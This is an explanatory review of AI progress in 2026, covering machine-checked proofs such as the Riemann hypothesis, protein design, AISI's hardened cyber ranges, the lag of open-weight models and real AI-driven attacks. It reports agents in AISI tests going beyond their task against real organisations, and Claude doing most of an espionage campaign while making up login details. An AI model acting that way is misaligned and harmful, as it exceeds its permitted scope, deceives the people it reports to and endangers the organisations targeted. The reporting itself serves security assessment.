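Some of the year's most impressive AI proofs were of theorems that had already been proved. Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2, has had an accepted proof since the 1990s. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checkable proof. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026).

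The classification of finite simple groups was a much bigger job. It lists the basic building blocks from which mathematicians can construct every finite system of symmetries, and the human proof, by many authors, runs to about 15,000 pages. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company Axiom Math announced on 26 October that its staff and dozens of agents had produced a computer-checked version in 24 days. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

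An agent that formalises a known proof has to fill in the steps that human authors skipped as obvious and keep thousands of definitions consistent, but it doesn't have to find the main idea. These projects are good evidence that AI teams can sustain very long correct arguments, but weak evidence that they can discover new ones. Within a month, mathematicians needed the same skill to check discoveries that were too long for people to read.

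### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the prime numbers, which have no divisors except 1 and themselves. Primes become rarer among larger numbers, and mathematicians have a good formula for roughly how many there are up to any size. The errors in that formula depend on the zeta function, which begins as a simple sum,

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

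and extends to nearly all complex numbers *s*. The hypothesis states that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every *s* at which this function equals zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. On a graph of the complex numbers, these zeros all lie on one vertical line.

If they do, the count of primes can never stray far from the formula. Write π(*x*) for the number of primes up to *x* and li(*x*) for the estimate. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that the hypothesis implies, for every *x* from 2,657 upwards,

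$$|\pi(x) - \mathrm{li}(x)| < \frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}$$

where the π on the right is the ordinary 3.14159. Up to one trillion there are 37,607,912,018 primes. The bound guarantees that the estimate is off by less than about 1.1 million, and the true error is 38,263. People had already counted that far by computer, but no count could rule out a large error somewhere beyond it.

In August 2026 the Riemann hypothesis still looked out of reach. Anthropic had asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove it. Claude failed, but it did prove that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, up from the previous bound of 41.6%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution. The number theorist James Maynard told TechSpot that there was "no pathway for any of these approaches" to reach it. He may have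 been right about those methods, because the eventual proof apparently grew out of a different argument, but his remark was no guide to how soon a proof would come.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November. It also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe how primes are spread among sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on.

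By Alpöge's account, he had worked with Claude for months and saw how to combine two quite different ideas in a simplified setting. He then steered the work towards the corresponding situation in the real problem. From there Claude did most of the technical work, some of which was outside his expertise, including choosing the length of a chain of repeated steps in the argument. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is a joint achievement, and we can't tell from a single collaboration how far Claude would have got with a less knowledgeable partner.

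*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that experts had no paper to read, only a four-page note and the Lean code. The code ran to 17 million lines. Within a day, the volunteers who maintain Lean's main mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) explains how they did it.

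They checked the statement first, since a correct proof of the wrong statement wouldn't prove the hypothesis. Mathlib already contained a version of the hypothesis that specialists had vetted, so Alpöge couldn't have worded it to suit his proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes that version. Two independent programs confirmed that his final theorem matched the Mathlib version exactly. Dozens of people also compiled the code on their own machines and got the same raw proof file.

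Several programs then checked that file, an inert copy of the proof that malicious code in the original could not have affected. Different people had written the programs in different programming languages, so a bug in one would be unlikely to appear in the others. Two of them have been formally proven to be unable to accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound.

This is a higher standard than any journal applies, but the proof didn't explain why the hypothesis is true. Alpöge expected others to simplify the argument a great deal, and that work began quickly. A 76,000-line version, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, appeared on 25 November. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) confirmed both versions with his own computer checks.

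### Spanning trees and a race between two companies

Three days after the Riemann proof, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). If a company wants to connect a thousand towns by cable and knows the price of every possible link, the minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects them all. A linear-time algorithm finds it in time proportional to the number of possible links.

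Computer scientists already had a linear-time algorithm that makes random choices. The best one without randomness was slower by a factor called the inverse Ackermann function (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). This factor grows so slowly that it stays below 5 for any network that could physically exist. The new algorithm therefore has little practical use, but whether such an algorithm could exist had been a major open question for decades, and Moshkovitz had spent about two years on it.

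Khanna and his co-authors wrote that OpenAI's 6.2 Astra had "entirely generated" the main ideas, with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They carefully checked the argument, simplified it and made it clearer. Alpöge, by contrast, had contributed ideas at the start and left the explanation for later. Other researchers took up the result almost immediately. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), a November paper on the related problem of finding the shortest routes through a network, cites it and acknowledges help from two versions of Astra with some of its own proofs.

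On the same day as the spanning-tree paper, Anthropic released a proof of a conjecture by Leslie Valiant from the late 1970s, and OpenAI released another hours later. The conjecture compares two formulas for combining the numbers in a square table, the determinant and the permanent. They differ only in some plus and minus signs, but the determinant is easy to compute and Valiant believed the permanent is not. Both companies showed that the work needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Anthropic's bound is slightly stronger, and Aaronson thought the techniques looked similar. OpenAI presumably had its proof ready before it saw Anthropic's. Two leading companies could evidently solve problems this hard at about the same time, so neither proof looks like luck.

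### Proteins in a laboratory

A designed protein has to be tested in a laboratory, because a proof checker can't show whether it works. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) reported on 24 November that the company's general-purpose models could design new proteins through reasoning and code, a task usually done with specialised biology models. The aim was to design proteins that bind to chosen target molecules, as many drugs do. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding to all five targets.

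About 11% of the protein designs bound to their targets, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026), which summarises a report by Nature. That rate is useful because a laboratory that tested 20 designs, each with an independent 11% chance, would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds (1 − 0.89²⁰). Real targets differ in difficulty, so the chance would be higher for some and lower for others.

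Specialised models helped supply the proteins' sequences and choose which candidates to test. The 11% therefore measures the whole system, and GPT-6.2 alone might do better or worse. A fair test of its contribution would compare the whole system with the specialised models alone, on the same targets and with the same number of laboratory tests. Binding is also only an early step towards a drug, which must be safe and work in the body.

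Unlike most results in mathematics, this one can be given as a success rate, because a laboratory knows how many designs it tested. But the designs were selected before testing, so 11% is the success rate of the selected designs, not of everything the model proposed.

### What AI had not solved

By late November, the Millennium problems still open included P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture and half of the Yang–Mills problem, according to a Yam News report on all seven. OpenAI had published partial results on Hodge and on Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer. P versus NP asks, roughly, whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Nearly all experts believe the answer is no. Aaronson lowered his confidence in that answer from 97% to 95% when OpenAI and Anthropic disproved a stronger assumption about how hard such problems are.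 He raised it to 96% after the proofs of Valiant's conjecture, which is often seen as a warm-up for P versus NP.

Now that the Riemann hypothesis has been proved, the fact that a problem was still open in November is weak evidence that AI can't solve it. The search for elliptic curves of high rank is better evidence of how the models fall short. An elliptic curve is an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2, and its rank measures how many independent solutions in fractions it has. Between August and November, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) reports that these searches relied on a technique pioneered by the mathematician Noam Elkies in 2006. The models helped people get further with that technique but didn't find a better one. Mathematicians still don't know whether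 ranks have an upper limit.

### Are checkable tasks pulling away?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with verifiable results and on open-ended tasks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that slow adaptation by people and organisations will limit how quickly it has effects.

There is good reason to expect such a gap. If a program can check the answers, a company can train a model on millions of problems, and a user can let the model try a hundred times and keep the one attempt that succeeds. Neither is practical when a person has to spend an afternoon judging each attempt.

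The mathematics of 2026 supports them, because the gap appeared even within single papers. The model that proved the Unique Games Conjecture wrote up the proof so poorly that a leading specialist struggled to follow it. No program can reliably grade an explanation the way Lean can check a proof. Similarly, METR's staff judged none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful. Nearly all the autumn's results also answered questions that people had already posed precisely. An exception is Claude's August theorem about the zeros, which the model found while failing at something else. In Axios's *AI is changing math* (2026), the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland said this went beyond "just solving specific problems that are fed into it".

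Other cases fit this pattern less well. The record for elliptic curves is easy to check, since anyone can verify that the listed solutions are independent, but progress there was modest and relied on a human method. On the Remote Labor Index, where people judge the work, the best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only checkable tasks improve. This doesn't refute the claim that the gap between checkable tasks and other tasks is growing, because that would require measuring both on one scale, which nobody has.

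The time and money needed to check a task may matter more than whether it can be checked at all. Lean can reject a faulty step almost instantly and at almost no cost, while a judge on the Remote Labor Index may need 20 minutes and a protein needs laboratory tests. A field may take years to decide whether a new research question was worth asking. If so, models should improve more slowly at protein design than at proof-writing, but their progress in protein design should speed up as laboratories automate their tests. Evaluators could also test the skill that was weakest in October by asking specialists to compare explanations of the same proof by models and by mathematicians, without knowing who wrote which, and repeating the comparison with each new model.

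## Autumn 2026: a hardened test network and the open-weight models

In 10 of 122 runs of an AISI hacking test in late July 2026, AI agents went beyond their task and acted against real people and organisations, but AISI's *Incident Report* found no resulting harm. AISI paused its riskiest tests while it tightened security. On 1 October, its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most testing could resume.

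AISI's new ranges that autumn were harder than The Last Ones, the weakly defended company network that Mythos Preview had been the first to complete. On 1 December AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest range in every completed run. A week later it reported that a Chinese model that anyone can download had caught up with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had withdrawn for part of June because of US restrictions.

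### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy. It worked with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the NCSC reviewed the security design. The range imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate parts for office work, administration and research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists some of its protections: staff log in through one central system, administrators have a dedicated workstation, the network signs or encrypts internal traffic, and security software runs on the machines.

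The designers of earlier ranges planted a weak path for models to find. Zero Energy has no planted path, so nobody could be sure beforehand that a complete attack was possible. This makes a failure hard to interpret, but a success is stronger evidence than one on a range with a known solution. The agent starts on a computer with access to the network but has no login details. Its only instruction is to gain administrator control of the research systems.

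The results below come from Zorz and from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra has one fewer run because an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

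In spring, ten runs per model left a lot of doubt about how often each model would succeed. The autumn results leave less doubt because every completed run succeeded. Twelve successes in twelve runs give a 95% confidence interval from about 76% to 100%, and GPT-6 Astra's eleven in eleven give one from about 74% to 100%. Both models might sometimes fail on this network, but they would very probably succeed most of the time. GPT-6 Astra's success rate would still be 92% if its interrupted run counted as a failure.

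GPT-5.6 Sol, included for comparison, never solved Zero Energy, although in July it had been one of the two models that came closest to completing The Last Ones on average. GPT-6 Astra, released about two months later, solved it every time. The gap in ability between them isn't necessarily enormous, because small gains in reliability add up over a long attack.

GPT-6.2 Astra took about 36% as long as its predecessor and cost about 39% as much. The two Astra models differ in the table only in time and cost, so the range was already saturated for them the first time AISI used it. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73.1 million tokens, less than the 100 million AISI allowed per attempt in spring. At Mythos Preview's expected price, each completed attack on The Last Ones would have cost up to about $1,400. GPT-6.2 Astra completed a harder range for roughly an eighth of that.

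AISI was also struck by how the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as describing "original and experimental security research", which AISI had not seen in earlier tests. The range may partly explain the difference. On The Last Ones, an agent could succeed by finding the weaknesses the designers had left for it, so it had less need to experiment.

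### What the test conditions rule out

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the models had their hacking safeguards off during testing. The results still support the conclusion about the models' underlying ability, but they don't show what a customer could do with the public versions.

OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that, in the company's tests of attempts to get around those safeguards, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who made ten attempts would still have about a 59% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent (1 − 0.915¹⁰), but they aren't, partly because OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk. A whole attack would also require the model to keep answering requests for hours.

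The lack of defenders is a more serious limitation. Security software ran automatically on the range, but no person or AI system responded to what it detected. The results still show that the models can get through a network with good automatic defences, but not that they could do so while a security team tried to stop them, because AISI didn't test that. Such a team would have 15.4 hours to notice the median run, although the fastest run would fit into a single night. AISI accepts that the test cannot show whether the models could avoid detection, stay in a real network for long or do damage there.

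A setup error also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. The test is therefore poor evidence that they could have got in from outside. It is still good evidence about the later steps, since they had no login details and had to take control of the research systems. The error can't fully explain their success, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and failed every time.

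Several smaller differences from real networks make the result harder to generalise:

- One built-in Windows protection was off because it didn't work well inside the simulation.
- The software had no updates from September 2026 or later, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. A fully updated network might have held out longer.
- The network was small, with no cloud services, no real users and no forgotten old equipment.

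The last of these could have made the attack harder or easier. Cloud-based security tools might have hindered it, while careless users and forgotten machines would probably have helped. AISI notes that few organisations keep everything on their own premises.

AISI says a better scaffold, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve the results, and it regards them as a floor on the models' ability. The success rate on Zero Energy is already 12 out of 12, so better methods could only make that attack faster or cheaper. On harder targets, better methods could also raise the success rate, but the tests had no defenders, who could lower it. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which may be how criminals more commonly use them.

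### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

In September, GPT-6 Astra became the first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Critical is above "High", the level OpenAI applied to GPT-5.3-Codex as a precaution. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), a model rated Critical can, with suitable tools and access, find previously unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across several well-protected systems, without a human directing each step.

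OpenAI still released the model widely, but the rating led to tighter restrictions, including stricter isolation, monitoring, and encryption of saved versions of the model. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating at its launch in November.

A company may have reason to rate its own model's risk too low or too high. A "Critical" rating brings extra costs and scrutiny, but it also advertises how powerful the model is. AISI's result provides an outside check, because AISI is a government body and ran its test on a network that the NCSC had reviewed. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the threshold.

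Zero Energy provides the best evidence for the parts of the definition about autonomy and protected systems. The models carried out the attack without human help and found routes that AISI hadn't planted. But it is only one network, and those routes didn't necessarily rely on flaws unknown to the software's makers.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation from September, addresses that second weakness. It reports that the model found and exploited several previously unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, some of them in widely used software and mobile systems. The model's successful runs also cost substantially less, assuming the same price per token. Irregular described the flaws only in general terms because the affected products may still contain them.

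The two evaluations make a good case for the rating. Irregular's shows that GPT-6 Astra can find new flaws in real software, and AISI's shows that it can carry an attack through a protected network. Neither tested it against several organisations with people defending them. Someone who thinks "well-protected" should include a working security team could reasonably say that OpenAI set its rating before the evidence supported it. Setting it early may be right, though, for a threshold that triggers precautions. If OpenAI had waited for AISI's report, GPT-6 Astra would have been on the market for almost three months before the extra restrictions applied.

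### The NCSC's advice

The NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), by its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, on the same day that AISI's results came out. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the NCSC as calling the Zero Energy result "a significant step up in cyber capability".

The NCSC told organisations that any analysis of their cyber risks from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date, according to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*. *OpenAI五小时攻破最难“黑客考题”* (陈, 2026), a fuller account in Chinese from the business news site Yicai, lists three further steps: taking systems offline if they don't need the internet, patching flaws within hours, and promptly retiring old systems that nobody can maintain. In that account, Haigh also says the newest models could quite probably break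 into some British company networks, given the standard of security the NCSC usually sees.

AISI's test can't support that claim by itself, because Zero Energy had no defenders. But Haigh bases it partly on what the NCSC knows about ordinary companies, many of which presumably have weaker protections than Zero Energy did. Some may have nobody watching their networks at night, so the lack of defenders in the test is less of an objection for them.

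Haigh acknowledges that the recommended measures are familiar and that only the urgency is new. They resemble the measures in the Five Eyes warning of June, but that warning did not name a model or cite a test. This time readers could look up the test and AISI's long list of caveats, and judge whether the advice followed from it.

Patching within hours is the hardest part to follow. An organisation can install a patch only after someone has written it, and in November maintainers of open-source software were still working through thousands of flaws that Anthropic had reported. Many organisations also test updates before they install them, because a faulty one can stop a business from working. An organisation can disconnect systems from the internet without waiting for anyone else, and doing so also protects them against flaws that nobody has found yet.

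### How far behind are open-weight models?

The results above are all for closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. AISI published its first estimate of the lag between closed and open-weight models in July 2026. On hacking tasks, the best open-weight models performed about as well as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. In AISI's internal tests of models from January to September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

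To get this figure, AISI finds an older closed model that scored about the same as a new open-weight one, and counts the months between their releases. It tested the models on 70 separate hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and on its ranges. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex on the separate tasks, which puts it four months behind. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the separate tasks but scored below the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones.

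The open-weight models therefore did worse on long attacks than on single tasks, as closed models had about a year earlier. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to maximize their performance.

The open-weight models were much cheaper to run. A 100-million-token attempt at the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, but that helps only if V4-Pro sometimes succeeds.

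Open-weight models could stay the same number of months behind the leading models and still fall further behind in ability if progress speeds up. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a model five months behind can handle tasks about half as long as the leaders can. If it doubles every three months, the same lag means tasks about a third as long.

The lag also depends on when it is measured, because it grows while the best open-weight model stays the same and shrinks suddenly when a better one appears. In July, UK AISI / CAISI published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Moonshot released its next version three months later.

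### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared it with Anthropic's June model on three new ranges. AISI concluded that K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach that level of ability, and that the lag had stayed broadly the same.

The new ranges have stronger protections than The Last Ones. One of them, Doing Life, is a small company network that follows baseline security guidance. For example, every machine runs antivirus software, and weaker login methods are disabled. Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on Doing Life in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. Kimi also succeeded once on a harder version of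 Doing Life. Neither model completed Zero Energy.

Each model had only ten attempts, so "comparable" means AISI saw no clear difference, and either model could be considerably better than the other. The results show that a downloadable model can sometimes complete an attack on a network with baseline protections.

The results are also mildly encouraging about those protections. Mythos 5 had finished The Last Ones in more than half of its attempts in July, but it finished Doing Life in only two in ten. The two ranges differ in other ways too, so the protections may not account for all of the drop. A better test would run the same network with and without the protections.

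In *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, Faisal (2026) reports that both models used the same agent software and had no internet connection. AISI switched off the safeguards on Mythos 5 but tested Kimi as Moonshot had released it, and Kimi refused none of the tasks. So the main caveat about the Astra results, that ordinary users get a more restricted model than AISI tested, doesn't apply to Kimi.

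Martin (2026) reported in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that each successful attack with Kimi cost about $42. If that figure excludes failed attempts and they cost the same, an attacker with a 30% success rate would spend about $140 per success. AISI gave no comparable figure for Mythos 5.

A developer of an open-weight model can try to make it less useful to hackers before release, for instance by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. This might offer little protection even if test scores clearly drop. If the removal lowered the model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks from 90% to 80%, a user who tried each task twice would still succeed 96% of the time, assuming the attempts were independent.

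Removing material from a model's training data is harder for users to undo than teaching the model to refuse. Users can often strip refusals out of an open-weight model easily, but to add the missing knowledge they would have to train the model on the removed material themselves, which takes more skill and money. However, hacking overlaps heavily with ordinary programming and system administration, so a developer who removed enough material to make a model harmless might also make it much worse at the work its customers want.

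### Why the lag matters to policy

The developer of a closed model can ban users, improve its safeguards or withdraw the model. None of this works on an open-weight model once people have copies. Restrictions on closed models therefore mostly delay the spread of an ability, and the lag between closed and open-weight models is a rough estimate of that delay. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.

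GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. If open-weight models take 4 to 7 months to match it, they will do so between January and April 2027. The NCSC also expects open-weight models to have similar hacking abilities in 2027, according to 陈. The January-to-April forecast could easily be wrong, because it assumes that open-weight developers can keep up with an unusually large jump. AISI warned in July that its estimate didn't predict whether these developers would match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in spring. Kimi's results on the new ranges suggest that Moonshot did, but they don't show that other developers can, or that Moonshot can do it again.

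Even seven months is short compared with the time repairs take. Almost seven months after Project Glasswing began, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Large companies can repair their own software faster. But an organisation that has to replace old equipment may need several years, so a head start of a few months won't be enough for it.

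The lag also limits what a government can achieve by restricting a single model. The Commerce Department restricted Mythos 5 on 12 June, and Moonshot published a comparable model's weights less than five months later. Even if Commerce had kept the restriction in place, foreign users would have had an alternative by November. That is a reason to use a restriction to get particular repairs done by a set date, rather than rely on it for lasting protection. The 30 days of early access in Trump's June order are also worth having, because they could lengthen a five-month head start by about a fifth.

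Nobody can limit the misuse of an open-weight model after it is published. In its July analysis, AISI found no approach that guarantees safety, but thought that combining several measures could meaningfully reduce the risk. Some of these measures concern how developers train their models, and governments outside China have no obvious way to impose them on a company like Moonshot. These governments have more control over how well prepared their own organisations are for the next such model.

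## What attackers have done with AI outside the tests

Cyber ranges show what a model can do to a simulated network, and even Zero Energy, the hardest of AISI's ranges, had no defenders. Attacks on real organisations provide a check on those results, though much less about them becomes public. By November 2026, criminals and state-sponsored groups were using AI agents against real targets, mostly through old weaknesses. Attackers were also exploiting more flaws than in 2025, but the published figures don't show how much of the extra damage was due to AI.

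### An espionage campaign run largely by Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and disclosed that November. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025), the group broke into some of the targets, and Anthropic then banned the accounts involved.

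Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation by itself, according to a law firm's summary of the report, Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*. That figure measures Claude's share of the work, not how well it would have done without people. The human operators chose the targets and approved the most important steps. Those decisions may have taken little time, but they determined whether the rest of the work was worth doing.

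A model that usually fails can still be useful to an attacker who doesn't mind which target it breaks into. Claude Opus 4.6, which came out about five months after the campaign, never finished The Last Ones, AISI's weakly defended company network. But an agent in that test has one target and no human help, while GTG-1002 had people to guide the model and about 30 organisations to try. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, the group would have had a 96% chance of getting into at least one (1 − 0.9³⁰).

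Anthropic also reported that Claude often overstated its findings to the attackers and sometimes made them up, for instance by claiming to have login details that didn't work. People had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A false claim of success matters more in a real network, where an intruder who acts on it wastes time and may set off an alarm, than in a capture-the-flag test, where a computer rejects a wrong flag.

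Some security researchers doubted the report. Dan Tentler, who runs the security company Phobos Group, found it hard to believe that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else could. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that would let other defenders look for the same intruders. Without those traces or Claude's logs, outsiders couldn't check the 80 to 90% figure. Anthropic's interests don't settle whether the report is reliable, since publishing it advertised Claude's abilities but also meant admitting that its safeguards had failed. The general claim that agents can do much of the work in a real attack looks more plausible after what the NCSC reported a year later.

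### From a warning to "a marked rise"

In September 2026 the NCSC still described attackers' use of AI as mainly a future problem. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that software makers had issued patches at record rates since the Five Eyes warning in June, but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks.

The agency gave a stronger warning in its annual review, published on 3 November. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, spoke of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. Martin notes that experts had still not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws being found. The agency considered it "highly likely" that a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure would use AI-powered malware by 2028. (Ransomware locks up a victim's files until the victim pays.) It also expected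 China and Russia to be using AI routinely in their cyber operations by then. China was probably the best equipped to attack infrastructure in this way, according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026).

Three weeks later, on 24 November, the NCSC reported in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026) that the rise had begun, and described what it had seen since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that organisations in several sectors had suffered incidents involving "agentic offensive frameworks", which are scaffolds that let an AI model run hacking tools. Their makers had intended them for authorised security tests. The most prominent, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October, and the FBI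 had warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

None of the weaknesses were new, and the agents' tools offered nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. The agents were faster, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run at scale. They were also noisy, which made them easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that later versions might be stealthier. It thought ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Still, some incidents caused downtime and others gave attackers a foothold for later activity (Faisal, 2026, *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*).

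The two November statements conflict less than they seem to. The annual review covers the year to 31 August 2026, according to one of its chapters, the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), so its figures end just before the rise began. Also, one statement concerns incidents and the other concerns newly exploited flaws. An attacker who breaks into a hundred organisations through one old flaw adds a hundred incidents but no newly exploited flaws.

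Martin's account of the post gives no count for the "marked" rise. Some of the rise may come from attackers who switched to AI tools for break-ins they would have attempted anyway. In that case, AI-assisted attacks could multiply while the total number of attacks hardly changed.

### A constant share of a doubled total

VulnCheck, the security firm that criticised Project Glasswing, found that the share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4% in 2026. This sounds reassuring, but the number of recorded flaws had doubled. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, gives totals from the tracking site CVE.ICU of 48,150 flaws for 2025 and 97,664 for 2026 up to the morning of 14 November. Applying the same share to both gives

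$$0.014 \times 48{,}150 \approx 674, \qquad 0.014 \times 97{,}664 \approx 1{,}367$$

or about twice as many exploited flaws, with six weeks of the year still to go. If flaws kept arriving at the same average rate, 2026 would end with about 112,000 recorded and 1,570 exploited, 2.3 times the 2025 figure. For the number of exploited flaws to have stayed at 674, the share would have had to fall to about 0.7%.

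Other counts show a smaller rise. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a list of flaws that it has confirmed attackers are using. One of the two counts of this list comes from KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026). The other is by Talos, the threat research unit of the network company Cisco, and is reported in Hinton's *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (2026). Google's figures come from Greig's *Google* (2026).

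| Count | What it covers | Rise in exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck's share applied to CVE.ICU's totals | 2025 and 2026 to mid-November | About 100% |
| Google | 127 in all of 2025, 141 in January to August 2026 | 11% in total, about 67% per month |
| CISA's list, counted by KBY Technologies | 324 additions in 2026 to 27 November | 45% |
| CISA's list, counted by Talos | Year to October 2026 | 37% |

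Talos found that recorded flaws rose 105% over the same period, so on its figures the exploited share fell by about a third (1.37 ÷ 2.05 = 0.67). VulnCheck's estimate implies about ten times as many exploited flaws as Google's count, so the organisations evidently apply very different standards of evidence. All of them found more exploitation than in 2025, but they disagree about whether it grew as fast as the discovery of flaws.

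The share is also a poor guide to danger while the number of disclosed flaws is growing so fast. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, by Google's count, so in November attackers had had only a few months to use many of the year's flaws. The final share for 2026 may be higher. AI tools also report many flaws that would be hard to use in practice, which lowers the share without making anyone safer. Microsoft's October release covered 1,415 flaws, only one of which attackers were already using.

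VulnCheck found in July that attackers had used about 1% of the flaws discovered with AI (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). That is slightly below the share for all flaws, but the flaws found with AI were probably newer than average.

### Who gains more from AI?

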